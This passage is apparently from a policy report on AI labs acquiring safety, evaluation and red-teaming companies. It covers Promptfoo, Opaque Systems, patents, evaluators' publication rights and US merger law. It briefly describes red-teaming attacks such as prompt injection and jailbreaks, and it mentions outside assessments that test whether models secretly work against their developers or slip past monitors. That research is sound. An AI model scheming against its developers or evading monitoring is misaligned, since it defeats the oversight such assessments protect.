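Humanloop's customers had the easiest choice of replacement. In its migration guide, the company described "many great tools" for evaluation and recommended Keywords AI, Langfuse and Braintrust, according to Keywords AI's *Humanloop Is Sunsetting* (2025). Within hours of the first email appearing online, two competitors, Agenta and PromptLayer, offered to help customers move. Langfuse was still advertising for customers a year later. Context.ai's customers could probably turn to some of the same tools.

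Neptune published instructions for moving data to Comet, ZenML, Lightning AI and several smaller services, and wrote a program to export old records. Customers who missed the deadline permanently lost their experiment history, which can matter more to a research team than losing the software.

Stainless customers had at least half a dozen alternatives, but switching could break other people's programs. A standard API description does not record every choice that Stainless made, such as the name of each function in the library. If a new generator picks different names, programmers who use the library have to rewrite their code. Scalar stresses this problem partly because its own generator can read Stainless's settings file. Customers can also maintain the libraries by hand. APIMatic estimates that even a small API would need the full-time work of 0.5 to 1.5 senior engineers, which makes its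 own product look cheap by comparison.

Free software offers some protection against another closure. Volunteers maintain OpenAPI Generator, which can produce libraries for 80 combinations of language and framework, though Scalar says the results are rarely as polished as Stainless's. An independent programmer has released a free generator that reads Stainless's settings file, but it supports only Python so far. APIMatic discusses on its website whether it might be bought one day, and declines to promise that it won't be.

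On 17 September 2026, four months after Anthropic bought Stainless, the competing company Speakeasy released the code of its generator under an open-source licence as part of a partnership with Google. If the press is right that Google was a Stainless customer, then Google lost one tool through the deal and helped make a similar one public. The timing and the partnership do not prove that the purchase caused the release. Still, a large customer that loses a supplier has the motive and the money to support another, which makes foreclosure less rewarding for the buyer.

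These markets were crowded, and any competent software company could reproduce most of the products. A company that tests models for dangerous abilities would be harder to replace if its value lay in secret test tasks and years of results from earlier models. Its former customers could hire another tester, but they could not repeat the old tests on a new model to see whether it was more dangerous than earlier ones.

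## Safety companies whose products survived the sale

In March 2026, OpenAI bought Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses, and kept the product available. It later decided to close a testing service of its own and recommended Promptfoo to that service's users. Customers of Humanloop and Neptune, by contrast, had to find other suppliers. The complaint about Promptfoo concerns its independence, because OpenAI now owns a tool that people use to compare OpenAI's models with its competitors'.

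### What Promptfoo does

Ian Webster started Promptfoo as a free project on nights and weekends while leading the language model team at the messaging company Discord. Ordinary security scanners could not detect new kinds of failure in AI products, such as a chatbot promising a customer something it had no authority to offer, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded the company in 2024.

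Some developers use Promptfoo to compare models. They write a file listing the prompts, the models and a set of test cases, each with a condition a good answer must meet. In one example from *Promptfoo*, Cankurt's review of the software, the answer to a question about the capital of France must contain the word "Paris". For other conditions, a second language model judges the answer against a written standard, such as being clear to a non-technical reader. Promptfoo then shows the models' answers side by side with their pass rates and response times.

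Others use it for red-teaming. The developer describes the application's purpose, and Promptfoo generates attacks to suit it. For example, it might try to get another customer's details from a travel-booking assistant. When an attack succeeds, the software records it, analyses why it worked and uses the result to look for deeper problems. Cankurt counts more than 50 types of weakness it can look for. They include prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions, and jailbreaks, which get a model to break its own rules.

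Promptfoo had 23 employees when it agreed to the sale. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had tried the software and 130,000 used it each month. They also claimed users at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Far fewer of those companies were probably paying, since only about 30 ran the commercial version in July 2025. Promptfoo's website listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the users.

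Promptfoo had raised about $23 million, and investors reportedly valued it at $86 million in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. OpenAI has not disclosed what it paid.

### What OpenAI and the founders promised

OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo on 9 March 2026, and a notice in Promptfoo's code repository dates the move to 16 March. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies to create and run AI agents. Agents on Frontier can work directly in a company's customer records and internal systems, and the first customers included Uber and the insurer State Farm. OpenAI therefore had an immediate commercial use for a tool that finds security problems in agents.

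OpenAI and Promptfoo both promised to continue the open-source project. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also said on X that Promptfoo would keep its current licence and that existing customers would still get support. Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep supporting a "diverse range of providers and models", but OpenAI's announcement does not mention competitors' models.

That difference may mean little, because the founders presumably agreed on the wording of their statement with OpenAI. Still, support for competitors' models is the part of the promise OpenAI has most reason to regret, and neither statement specifies how long that support will last.

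### The neutrality complaint

TinyFish, another AI company, published the fullest version of the complaint in its newsletter within days of the announcement. It argued that Promptfoo had been unusual because none of the developers whose models it tested owned it. Whoever owns a testing tool can influence which failures people look for and what they regard as safe enough. TinyFish compared the deal to accounting firms selling consulting services to the companies they audited, and to credit-rating agencies being paid by the companies whose debt they rated. It argued that commercial incentives gradually weakened scrutiny in both industries without anyone needing to act in bad faith.

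The comparison with auditors is only partly convincing. Investors relied on Arthur Andersen's opinion of Enron's accounts because they could not inspect the books. Promptfoo's users run the tests on their own applications and can read every answer. They can also read the code, so they could easily detect a test that favored OpenAI's models. The comparison would be much closer if OpenAI bought a company that tests unreleased models in private and publishes only its conclusions.

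An omission would be harder to detect than a biased test. If Promptfoo's staff neglected a kind of attack to which OpenAI's models were especially vulnerable, users could not tell from the code that a test was missing. Outsiders could check by testing the same models with an independent tool. Cankurt suggests Garak and DeepTeam for attacks that go deeper than Promptfoo's. If these tools found many more faults than Promptfoo did in OpenAI's models, but about the same number in other developers' models, that would suggest Promptfoo's tests were missing attacks that work on OpenAI's models.

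TinyFish offers no evidence of bias, and could hardly have had any so soon after the announcement. It also acknowledges that most development teams skip red-teaming because it requires a separate tool, so building it into the platform where they create agents should lead to more testing. A company that would otherwise have done no testing is better off with a tool owned by OpenAI.

Customers may leave even if the tests are fair. *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, an analysis by the research firm Sacra, argues that the problem is trust, not compatibility. Promptfoo still works with models from Anthropic, Google, Mistral, Cohere and many others, but companies that use several developers' models now have a reason to prefer a supplier that none of those developers owns. One alternative Sacra suggests is Protect AI, which belongs to the security company Palo Alto Networks, so a neutral supplier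 in this sense has to be independent of model developers but not of every large company.

Scale AI lost customers after its deal with Meta. Promptfoo's sale to OpenAI poses a similar but smaller risk to its users, because its evaluations run on the developer's own computer and send prompts only to the models under test. A competitor can therefore use the free tool without sending OpenAI its results. This may not be true of a service that OpenAI runs for its customers.

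### OpenAI closes its own testing service

OpenAI's hosted Evals service overlapped with Promptfoo. Developers used Evals through a website or an API, and it could test other companies' models as well as OpenAI's own, according to OpenAI's *Evaluate external models*.

On 3 June 2026, less than three months after Promptfoo joined, OpenAI told developers that it would close the service. Existing tests became read-only on 31 October, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 30 November as the shutdown date for the website and API.

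OpenAI ended its own testing product and kept Promptfoo, the one it had bought, which is the reverse of a killer acquisition. This is strong evidence against shelving. OpenAI also has a reason to keep maintaining Promptfoo, because it has told its own customers to depend on it. The deal did reduce choice, because two separately owned testing products became one.

Moving to Promptfoo takes some work. OpenAI's guide explains how to recreate each test by hand, and describes Promptfoo as more portable than the old service. Some companies run tests automatically before releasing software, and Gonzales (2026) warns in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* that they may not notice if the tests stop running but the system still approves releases.

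### Promptfoo's code since the sale

Since Promptfoo is open source, outsiders can check some of the promises. In April 2026, its repository page listed the software as part of OpenAI and still under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. The page also still advertised comparisons between OpenAI's models and those of Anthropic, Google and Meta.

The page showed 8,187 commits, or saved changes to the code. A copy of the Promptfoo repository had 8,699 by August. The copy's owner may have made some of the extra commits, but an increase of about 500 in four months suggests that work continued at a good pace. The number of contributors also grew, from about 248 at the time of the sale to 394 in Cankurt's review, last updated on 6 November.

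The releases that Cankurt lists show that OpenAI was still paying people to make Promptfoo work with competitors' products after the sale. Version 0.121.9 must have come out after the sale, because it added support for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4 was still new when OpenAI announced the deal. The next version updated Promptfoo's connection to Anthropic's tools for building agents and improved support for models on Amazon's cloud.

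This evidence is less complete for the second half of 2026. The newest OpenAI language model in Cankurt's list is GPT-5.5, but by 1 October OpenAI was recommending GPT-6 models as replacements for older ones. The list may simply be out of date. Cankurt describes the future of the open-source project as unclear, despite the founders' promises.

The commercial side has changed more. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a documentation page, directs people who want open-source software to Promptfoo and offers large customers a managed service called OpenAI Red Teaming. Customers may use the service only on code and other assets they own or have permission to test. They also need OpenAI's written permission to look for security flaws in anyone else's code. These restrictions may be a sensible precaution against hackers, but they make the service less useful to independent researchers.

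Because Promptfoo has a free and a paid version, OpenAI could neglect the free one without closing it. It could reserve its best new attacks for paying customers and give the free version only routine updates. The free version would remain open source, as promised, but gradually become obsolete. OpenAI would still be using and selling the better technology, so this would be partial foreclosure, not shelving. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. New kinds of attack in the free version would be a better sign of continued investment than support for new models, which takes little work to add.

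Promptfoo therefore fails the third step of the test for shelving, because OpenAI uses the technology and lets outsiders use it too. It passes the first two steps, because the technology worked and OpenAI had at least a slight reason to dislike a tool that made it easy to compare its models with others.

### Opaque Systems and Anthropic

Opaque Systems is a less reassuring case. It sold confidential computing, which let customers use AI on sensitive records without exposing the records to whoever ran the computers. Anthropic made a deal for the company in October 2026.

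Opaque was not obviously failing. It raised $24 million in February 2026 at a valuation of about $300 million, according to OPAQUE (2026). In May its customers included Accenture, the software company ServiceNow and Anthropic itself, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In June it launched a new version of its platform, which produced records of AI agents' actions that outsiders could verify. The release included two open-source projects, which Converge Digest's *OPAQUE Launches Open Framework for Verifiable AI Agents and Secure MCP* (2026) describes. Agent Manifest gives each agent an identity that others can check, and Confidential MCP adds controls to a common method of connecting agents to data and tools.

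Reports describe Anthropic's deal with Opaque Systems differently. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) calls it an acquisition. *IA et informatique confidentielle* (LeMagIT, 2026) reports that Anthropic will absorb Opaque's technology and teams to make agents' work more secure. *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026) adds that Opaque is moving towards closing its business, although open-source work will continue.

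If Opaque closes, its customers will lose their supplier less than a year after investors valued the company at $300 million. They could switch to a competitor such as Fortanix, but moving a system that handles sensitive data is likely to be slow and expensive.

Anthropic most likely bought Opaque because it wanted the team and tools for itself, as OpenAI did with Neptune. It was already Opaque's customer and reportedly wants the technology for its own agents. It could also have a motive for shelving the technology, since a trustworthy record of what an AI agent did might embarrass the agent's developer if the agent broke its rules. But outsiders will keep part of the technology if the open-source projects continue.

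Confidential computing also depends less on a neutral owner than most testing does. The processor signs a statement of what software it is running, and a customer can check the signature against the chip maker's records. As long as someone still offers the product, the customer doesn't have to take the owner's word that the system is secure, but must still trust the chip maker and understand the software.

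Shelving would be more plausible if Anthropic released nothing based on Opaque's technology over the next year or two, or if the open-source projects stopped receiving updates. Either could also have an innocent cause, such as the departure of key engineers.

### Eleven sales since 2024

Most buyers of safety companies in the table below are neither frontier labs nor hyperscalers. They are mainly suppliers of security or business software.

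| Company | Buyer and date | Type of buyer | Main product | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco, October 2024 | Networking and security | Red-teaming and an AI firewall | Available within Cisco AI Defense |
| Context.ai | OpenAI, April 2025 | Frontier lab | Analysis of chatbot conversations | Closed |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks, April 2025 | Security | Model scanning and red-teaming | Apparently available |
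| Humanloop | Anthropic, August 2025 (staff only) | Frontier lab | Evaluation and monitoring | Closed |
| CalypsoAI | F5, September 2025 | Networking and security | Guardrails and red-teaming | Unconfirmed |
| Lakera | Check Point, September 2025 | Security | Guardrails | Apparently available |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI, March 2026 | Frontier lab | Evaluation and red-teaming | Available and open source |
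| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda, August 2026 | Software for developers | Security and compliance checks | Unconfirmed; absorption planned |
| Arize | Dynatrace, August 2026 | Software monitoring | Monitoring and evaluation | Available after the announcement |
| Haize Labs | Beacon, September 2026 | Owner of software companies | Red-teaming, guardrails and monitoring | Unconfirmed |
| Opaque Systems | Anthropic, October 2026 | Frontier lab | Confidential computing | Closing; open-source work to continue |

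The dates are mostly those of the announcements. "Available" means outsiders can get the technology, even under the buyer's brand. The evidence is weaker for Protect AI and Lakera than for the others. Sacra names Protect AI as an alternative to Promptfoo, and Cankurt's review, updated in November 2026, recommends Lakera's main product, Lakera Guard. But reviewers sometimes keep recommending a product after its owner has stopped improving it.

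The frontier labs OpenAI and Anthropic each made two of the 11 deals. The other seven buyers are neither frontier labs nor hyperscalers. Of the 11 products, five appear to be available, two have closed, one is closing and the status of three is unconfirmed.

Enkrypt AI and Haize Labs show why the three unconfirmed cases could turn out differently. Anaconda, which supplies software for data science and AI, bought Enkrypt to add security and compliance features to its platform, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). If Anaconda adds those features, Enkrypt's product will survive under another name.

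Haize Labs may be moving away from its original work, which was red-teaming for frontier labs and selling monitoring tools to large companies. *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026) reports that its new owner, Beacon, has 45 software businesses whose customers range "from campgrounds to construction companies". Haize's team is now Beacon's AI research group, and one of its main tasks is to build technology those businesses can share. If it stops testing frontier models, the labs will have lost an outside tester, although none of them bought it. The Apollo post warned about this kind of sideways drift, but here it was caused by a sale.

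### Do labs close more products than other buyers?

In all three cases where a product is known to have closed or to be closing, a lab bought the product or hired its staff. Only one of the four lab deals left the main product available. None of the other seven buyers is known to have closed what it bought.

If the type of buyer made no difference, the chance of all three closures falling among the four lab deals would be about 2.4%. But that assumes the three unconfirmed products are still available. If those three have closed too, the chance of at least three of the six closures falling among the lab deals is about 35%, and the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

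The result also depends on what counts as a safety company. Humanloop, Context.ai and Arize are safety companies only in a broad sense. Without them, only two lab deals remain, Promptfoo and Opaque, with one product available and the other closing. Of the other six buyers' products, three are available and three are unconfirmed. Two lab deals are too few to support a general claim about how labs treat safety companies.

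There is still a commercial reason to expect security companies to differ from the labs, because they, like Postman and Dynatrace, can sell what they buy alongside their other products. Promptfoo was an exception among the labs' purchases partly because OpenAI wanted to offer Promptfoo's technology to business customers.

The products in the table seem to have survived more often than the AI products in Bottan and Gautier's study, 82% of which closed. At most six of these 11 products (55%) have closed or are closing, but five of the deals are less than a year old, so more may well close. Most of the buyers are also smaller than the technology giants in that study and sell related products.

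### How the list was compiled and what it misses

The list combines the lab deals already described with seven sales of companies that offer AI security, testing or monitoring tools. It relies mainly on company announcements, press reports and product reviews. Because it covers known cases rather than a random sample, its percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole industry.

The table probably omits many sales. It has one deal from 2024 and five from 2025, while SecurityWeek tracked eight and 13 deals involving AI companies in those years. SecurityWeek may define an AI company more broadly, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Adding the missing sales could easily change the share that went to labs rather than other buyers.

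The most important gap is the lack of a systematic search of the hyperscalers' deals. The table contains no purchases by Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta, but they may have bought safety companies that it omits. Because some hyperscalers sell their own guardrails, searching their purchases would test the suspicion better than adding any number of deals by security companies.

Unannounced deals are harder to count. A large company can buy a four-person start-up, or hire its founders, without telling the press. If the start-up had few customers, nobody may complain when its website disappears. These deals are probably more likely than average to end in closure, and a buyer could use them to shelve a product with the least risk of discovery. Lists based on announcements therefore tend to make survival look more common than it is.

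Such a list also can't show whether a buyer is quietly neglecting a product it still sells. Outsiders who can't see the code of a product such as Lakera Guard would have to rely on release notes, tests of whether it stops newly discovered attacks, and the experience of customers who used it before and after the sale.

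## What labs do with safety patents and findings they already control

A lab that bought safety companies to shelve their work would probably also try to stop others from using the safety technology it already owned. Labs' patents, their contracts with outside testers and the tools they give away are therefore indirect evidence of why they buy companies. The patents do little to support this suspicion, but the labs' handling of test findings is less reassuring.

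### What the labs have patented

OpenAI owns 69 patent families, according to PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026). It filed 49 of them itself, none before mid-2022, and got the other 20 by buying the chip start-up Rain and the database company Rockset. PatentVest found no patents on methods of aligning models or on the basic design of models. Most of the patents OpenAI filed cover product features that competitors could see and copy, such as ChatGPT's memory.

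A few of OpenAI's patents cover practical safety measures. One covers a filter that flags sexual, hateful and violent material, and another covers a tool that removes personal information from text. The patents on agents that operate a computer include a check that blocks a planned action if the agent's description of it looks dangerous, which is a simple version of what monitoring companies sell. PatentVest connects all of these patents to OpenAI's own products or safety tools, so they appear to protect technology that OpenAI uses.

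A lab can end up with unused technology without meaning to suppress it. For example, several of the patents that came with Rain cover an analogue chip design that Rain itself abandoned for a digital one.

Anthropic has fewer patents and bought nearly all of them. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) counts 61 patents in 18 families, of which Anthropic originally filed only one. That one covers an agent that operates software. PatentVest traces the oldest of the others to IBM, which filed them before Anthropic existed.

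Labs could still be withholding alignment methods despite the lack of alignment patents, because they can keep a method secret instead of patenting it. Patent offices also keep most applications confidential for about 18 months, so recent filings may not have appeared yet. But when a lab publishes a method without patenting it, as OpenAI did with reinforcement learning from human feedback, it can no longer shelve the method, and nobody, including the lab, can patent it later.

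The largest gap in the evidence is in the data on Google, because nobody appears to have published how many of its parent company's AI patents concern safety.

### Whether labs enforce them

No frontier lab is known to have sued anyone over a safety patent. Lumenci found no litigation over any of Anthropic's patents as of September 2025. Checking this thoroughly for Google and Microsoft would require searching court records in several countries.

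Owners can hold patents for years before enforcing them. In July 2026 the University of Tennessee's licensing arm sued Anthropic over two neural-network patents that other inventors had often cited but the university had never enforced (Ritti, 2026, *US lawsuit against Anthropic highlights hidden value in aging AI patents*). The threat of such lawsuits gives a lab an ordinary reason to buy patents it doesn't plan to use. If a competitor sues, the lab can countersue with its own patents. Countersuing doesn't work against a university, which sells no AI products, but a lab can also buy a patent to keep it from going to someone who would sue over it.

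In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI in effect promises to use its patents "only defensively". If it keeps that promise, other people could use any safety method it has patented, even one it has no interest in using. But the promise does not protect anyone who threatens or sues OpenAI, helps others to do so, or engages "in activities that harm us or our users". MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024), written by patent lawyers, argues that these exceptions are broad enough to make the pledge weaker than it seems. OpenAI could argue that a competitor who takes its customers, or a tester who publishes an embarrassing result, harms it and so loses protection.

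The pledge also has no stated end date and no clear rule on withdrawal. *OpenAI's patent pledge*, a law journal article, identifies this as a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the pledge. A start-up that needed one of OpenAI's patents would be safer with a written licence.

### The Shared AI License Foundation

In April 2026, Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL). It goes further than a pledge because its members license patents to one another, so that they can develop AI without suing each other. Block and Figma also joined, and eBay and TD Bank joined as board observers.

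The licence covers foundation models (large general-purpose models on which companies build AI products) and the software needed to train and run them. *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026) reports that the licence excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and versions of a model built for a particular field. Members pay no royalties, only an annual fee of $25,000, with discounts for smaller companies. *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (CMS, 2026) adds that the licence applies worldwide and that members cannot transfer it or sublicense the patents.

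OpenAI, Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI had not joined SAIL when it launched. Scherer (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* that SAIL was still looking for members in late May.

The Shared AI License Foundation (2026) announced that its members had filed or acquired more than 33,000 patent families since 2019, but did not specify how many of them SAIL covers. In April Scherer described the 33,000 as patents on foundational AI. By the LexisNexis estimates in Scherer's article, only 4.3% of IBM's patents, 3% of Microsoft's and 1.7% of Meta's would qualify for the licence. About 41% of Anthropic's would, but its portfolio is so small that it supplies 0.3% of the shared patents. IBM and Microsoft together supply 92%.

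Whether SAIL could prevent shelving depends largely on how it treats patents that members buy after joining, which neither Scherer nor CMS explains. The licence does not seem to exclude patents just because a member bought them, since Anthropic bought almost all of its portfolio and much of it would qualify. But Anthropic owned most of those patents before SAIL existed, so the same may not apply to later purchases.

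Suppose a member lab buys a start-up that has patented a way to tell from a model's internal workings when the model is lying. The lab never uses the method. If the licence includes patents bought after joining, other companies would be in these positions:

| Who wants to use the method | Could they? |
|---|---|
| Another member, while training its own model | Yes, without asking the owner |
| Another member, in a lie detector for insurance companies | Probably not, because this is a specialised application |
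| A start-up that sells monitoring tools | Perhaps, if it joins, licenses its own qualifying patents in return, and its tools count as software for running foundation models |
| OpenAI or Google | Only if they join or the owner agrees |

Even the member in the first row would get only permission to use the method. The licence does not include the start-up's code, data or staff, so the member would have to build the tool from the patent's description. If the licence does not cover patents bought after joining, all four would need the owner's permission, and the lab could shelve the method wherever the patent applies.

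A sale would be less of a problem for members already using the method, because in the United States a patent's buyer generally has to respect the licences that earlier owners granted. Unless SAIL's agreement provides otherwise, those members could keep using the method after the lab sold the patent to an outsider.

SAIL weakens one motive for shelving, because a member gains less by buying a patent that its main competitors can use anyway. It doesn't remove the motive to avoid an expensive safety tool, since members have no duty to use one another's inventions. The car makers' 1955 cross-licence let competitors share patents too, but the US government accused those companies of also agreeing on what they would install and what they would pay outside inventors. There is no report of SAIL's members making such an agreement.

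### Who decides what outside evaluators publish

A lab that wanted to hide a bad test result would need to control what its testers publish, since patents would be little help.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a lab should not edit the key conclusions that outside evaluators make public, and OpenAI took a similar position within days. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could make public. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Reuters relied on two people who knew about the talks. They said both labs had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, although one added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

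The labs were worried about trade secrets, because evaluators who work inside a lab can see unreleased models and training methods and might take what they learn to a rival. Proposals included having the lab's staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

The worry is reasonable, and Scale AI's customers had a similar one when they left after its deal with Meta. But banning a testing company from working at two labs would give a lab part of what it could get by buying the company. The company would find it harder to compare the lab's models with competing labs' models, and would depend more on a single customer.

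Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all its work with evaluators. Evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it keeps the right to review and approve reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can tell readers about any large cuts.

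A lab with the right to approve a report, rather than only to remove details from it, can stop a damaging report from being published at all. Anthropic keeps this right over reports by new evaluators, who may also be the least willing to object and risk losing the work.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also stated that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A testing company bought by a lab would fail that standard. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is also in tension with it, because Anthropic pays Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding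 its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for understanding AI systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Depending on the assessment, the four can access unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the staff responsible for them. OpenAI wants them to focus first on models in training and models its own staff use.

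Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

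The rules are stricter for what Apollo learns in conversation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off during part of a training run. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, for example from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the assessment.

These terms allow OpenAI to withhold evidence, but they make it hard to do so without readers noticing. That helps prevent OpenAI from burying a result, though less than a right to publish the evidence would, because readers may have to trust Apollo's judgement about something they cannot check.

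METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR chooses what to investigate, but only within the run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to. The two organisations have also made a preliminary agreement for a separate test of OpenAI's monitors.

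Goodfire's researchers will study the insides of OpenAI's models to help monitor and fix training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements overall but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Some former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. Limited access can cause assessors to miss a problem and leave it out of their report, even if no one edits the report.

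### What the labs give away

The labs also release a lot of safety work they could have kept private. In May 2025 Anthropic published software for circuit tracing, which maps some of the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer. That October it released Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to hold long simulated conversations with a model and look for bad behaviour. The same month, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and use to check text against a written policy.

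In 2026 OpenAI kept Promptfoo open source after buying it. In November it published data on how quickly its models had improved at predicting text, which Mowshowitz calls an excellent sign. The data help outsiders judge how fast AI is advancing, though they are not a safety tool. Anthropic worked with METR on several outside reviews of its risk reports in the year to October 2026.

Releases of tools like Petri are good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI do not have a general policy of keeping safety technology out of use. A lab that wanted to avoid the cost of safety measures would be foolish to release such tools, because regulators and courts could then expect developers to use them, and the lab could not withdraw an open-source tool once people had copied it.

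Free safety tools are limited evidence of a lab's generosity, because they attract researchers and good publicity, and outsiders improve them at no cost to the lab. A free filter may also take customers from start-ups that sell one. Outsiders see only what a lab chooses to release, so it could publish a tool for testing anyone's model without disclosing the results of testing its own.

### From conduct to motive

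A lab that gives away interpretability software has little reason to spend billions on an interpretability company only to shelve its work. Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer of more than $5 billion because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. OpenAI then brought in Goodfire's researchers to work on its training runs, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted to keep the technology out of use.

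There is more reason to worry when the company produces findings. The dispute over evaluators' reports shows that labs care about what testers publish. Protecting trade secrets is a convincing reason for some of the control the labs sought, but the same terms could also protect a lab from embarrassment. Outsiders who see only the contract cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

A lab that can control by contract what a tester publishes has less need to buy the tester. A contract is cheaper, and it leaves the tester looking independent, which makes a good result more valuable to the lab. Buying the tester would make more sense if it refused the lab's terms, or if it had found a problem without the lab's help and owed the lab no confidentiality.

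General habits also can't show why a lab made a particular deal. A lab's researchers may publish freely while its executives, a month before an important release, consider buying a small company that has found something alarming. The best evidence of such a deal would be its timing, for example if a lab bought a tester after the two had argued over a report, and the report never appeared. There is no public record of such a dispute before OpenAI's deals for Context.ai and Promptfoo, or Anthropic's for Humanloop and Opaque.

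## What merger and patent law can do about shelving

If a lab bought a safety-testing company after a dispute over a report, a competition authority could demand the lab's emails and board papers. But to act against the purchase, the authority would have to show that it harmed competition, and shelving a safety tool doesn't always do that. Patent law offers little more help in the United States, where a patent owner can leave an invention unused and often still stop others from using it.

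### The test for an unlawful purchase

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, prohibits a company from buying all or part of another's shares or assets if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly" (U.S. Code, *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another*, 2024).

The word "may" means the authority doesn't have to prove that harm has already occurred or that the buyer meant to shelve the technology. The FTC or the Justice Department would normally start by defining a market, such as guardrails for language models. It would then try to show that the start-up competed in that market, or soon would have, and that few other suppliers could take its place. The buyer could answer that the start-up was failing or that customers had plenty of alternatives.

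This is fairly straightforward if a hyperscaler that sells guardrails buys a company with better ones and shuts it down. A lab that buys an evaluation company usually sells no competing tests, but section 7 does not require the two to be competitors. If a lab bought and shut down one of three companies that sell a certain kind of test, an authority could argue that competition among testers had suffered, although that would be an unusual case. Blankertz and colleagues complain that European and American authorities now dismiss most concerns about mergers between companies that don't compete, and they see little point in reviewing more deals unless that changes.

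The 2023 Merger Guidelines from the FTC and the Justice Department are more encouraging for a case about shelving. According to the National Law Review, Guideline 6 discusses how a dominant company can entrench its position by buying a small company that might later threaten it. Both agencies kept the guidelines after the change of administration in 2025 (The Fashion Law, *Merger Guidelines*). An FTC lawyer said in January 2026 that they were helping the agency assess AI deals (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*). But the guidelines do not bind judges, and a frontier lab with several strong competitors may not count as dominant.

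### Why the authorities may never hear of a small deal

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large enough purchase must notify both agencies and wait, normally for 30 days. The agencies can ask for more documents, which extends the wait. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) gives the dollar thresholds in force since 17 February 2026.

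| Value of the purchase | Must the companies notify? |
|---|---|
| Up to $133.9 million | No |
| $133.9 million to $535.5 million | Only if both companies are large enough |
| Over $535.5 million | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

In the middle band, a software start-up bought by a large company is generally "large enough" only if it has total assets of at least $26.8 million or annual sales of at least $267.8 million. A young company's assets are often little more than the cash left from its last fundraising. Promptfoo, Humanloop and Context.ai had each raised less than $26.8 million in total, so a lab could probably have paid $500 million for any of them without telling the authorities.

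The reported prices of Neptune and Stainless fall in the middle band, so whether their buyers had to notify regulators would have depended on balance sheets that are not public. OpenAI's offer of more than $5 billion for Goodfire would have required a filing, but outsiders might have learned little, because the law keeps filings confidential unless they become relevant to a legal case.

A purchase below the threshold can still be illegal. Under the U.S. Code's *Premerger notification and waiting period*, the agencies can challenge a purchase "at any time", whether or not they reviewed it first. The FTC, for example, brought its case over Questcor's purchase of Synacthen more than three years after the deal.

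Mergers are hard to challenge years after they close, and the harm is even harder to undo. In 2020 the FTC sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. A judge ruled for Meta in November 2025 because the FTC had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly, and the FTC appealed. Instagram and WhatsApp still existed, so they could at least be sold. If an AI lab had bought and closed a small testing company five years earlier, a court could order the lab to sell the patents and any surviving code, but could not make the former staff work together again.

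### Licence-and-hire deals

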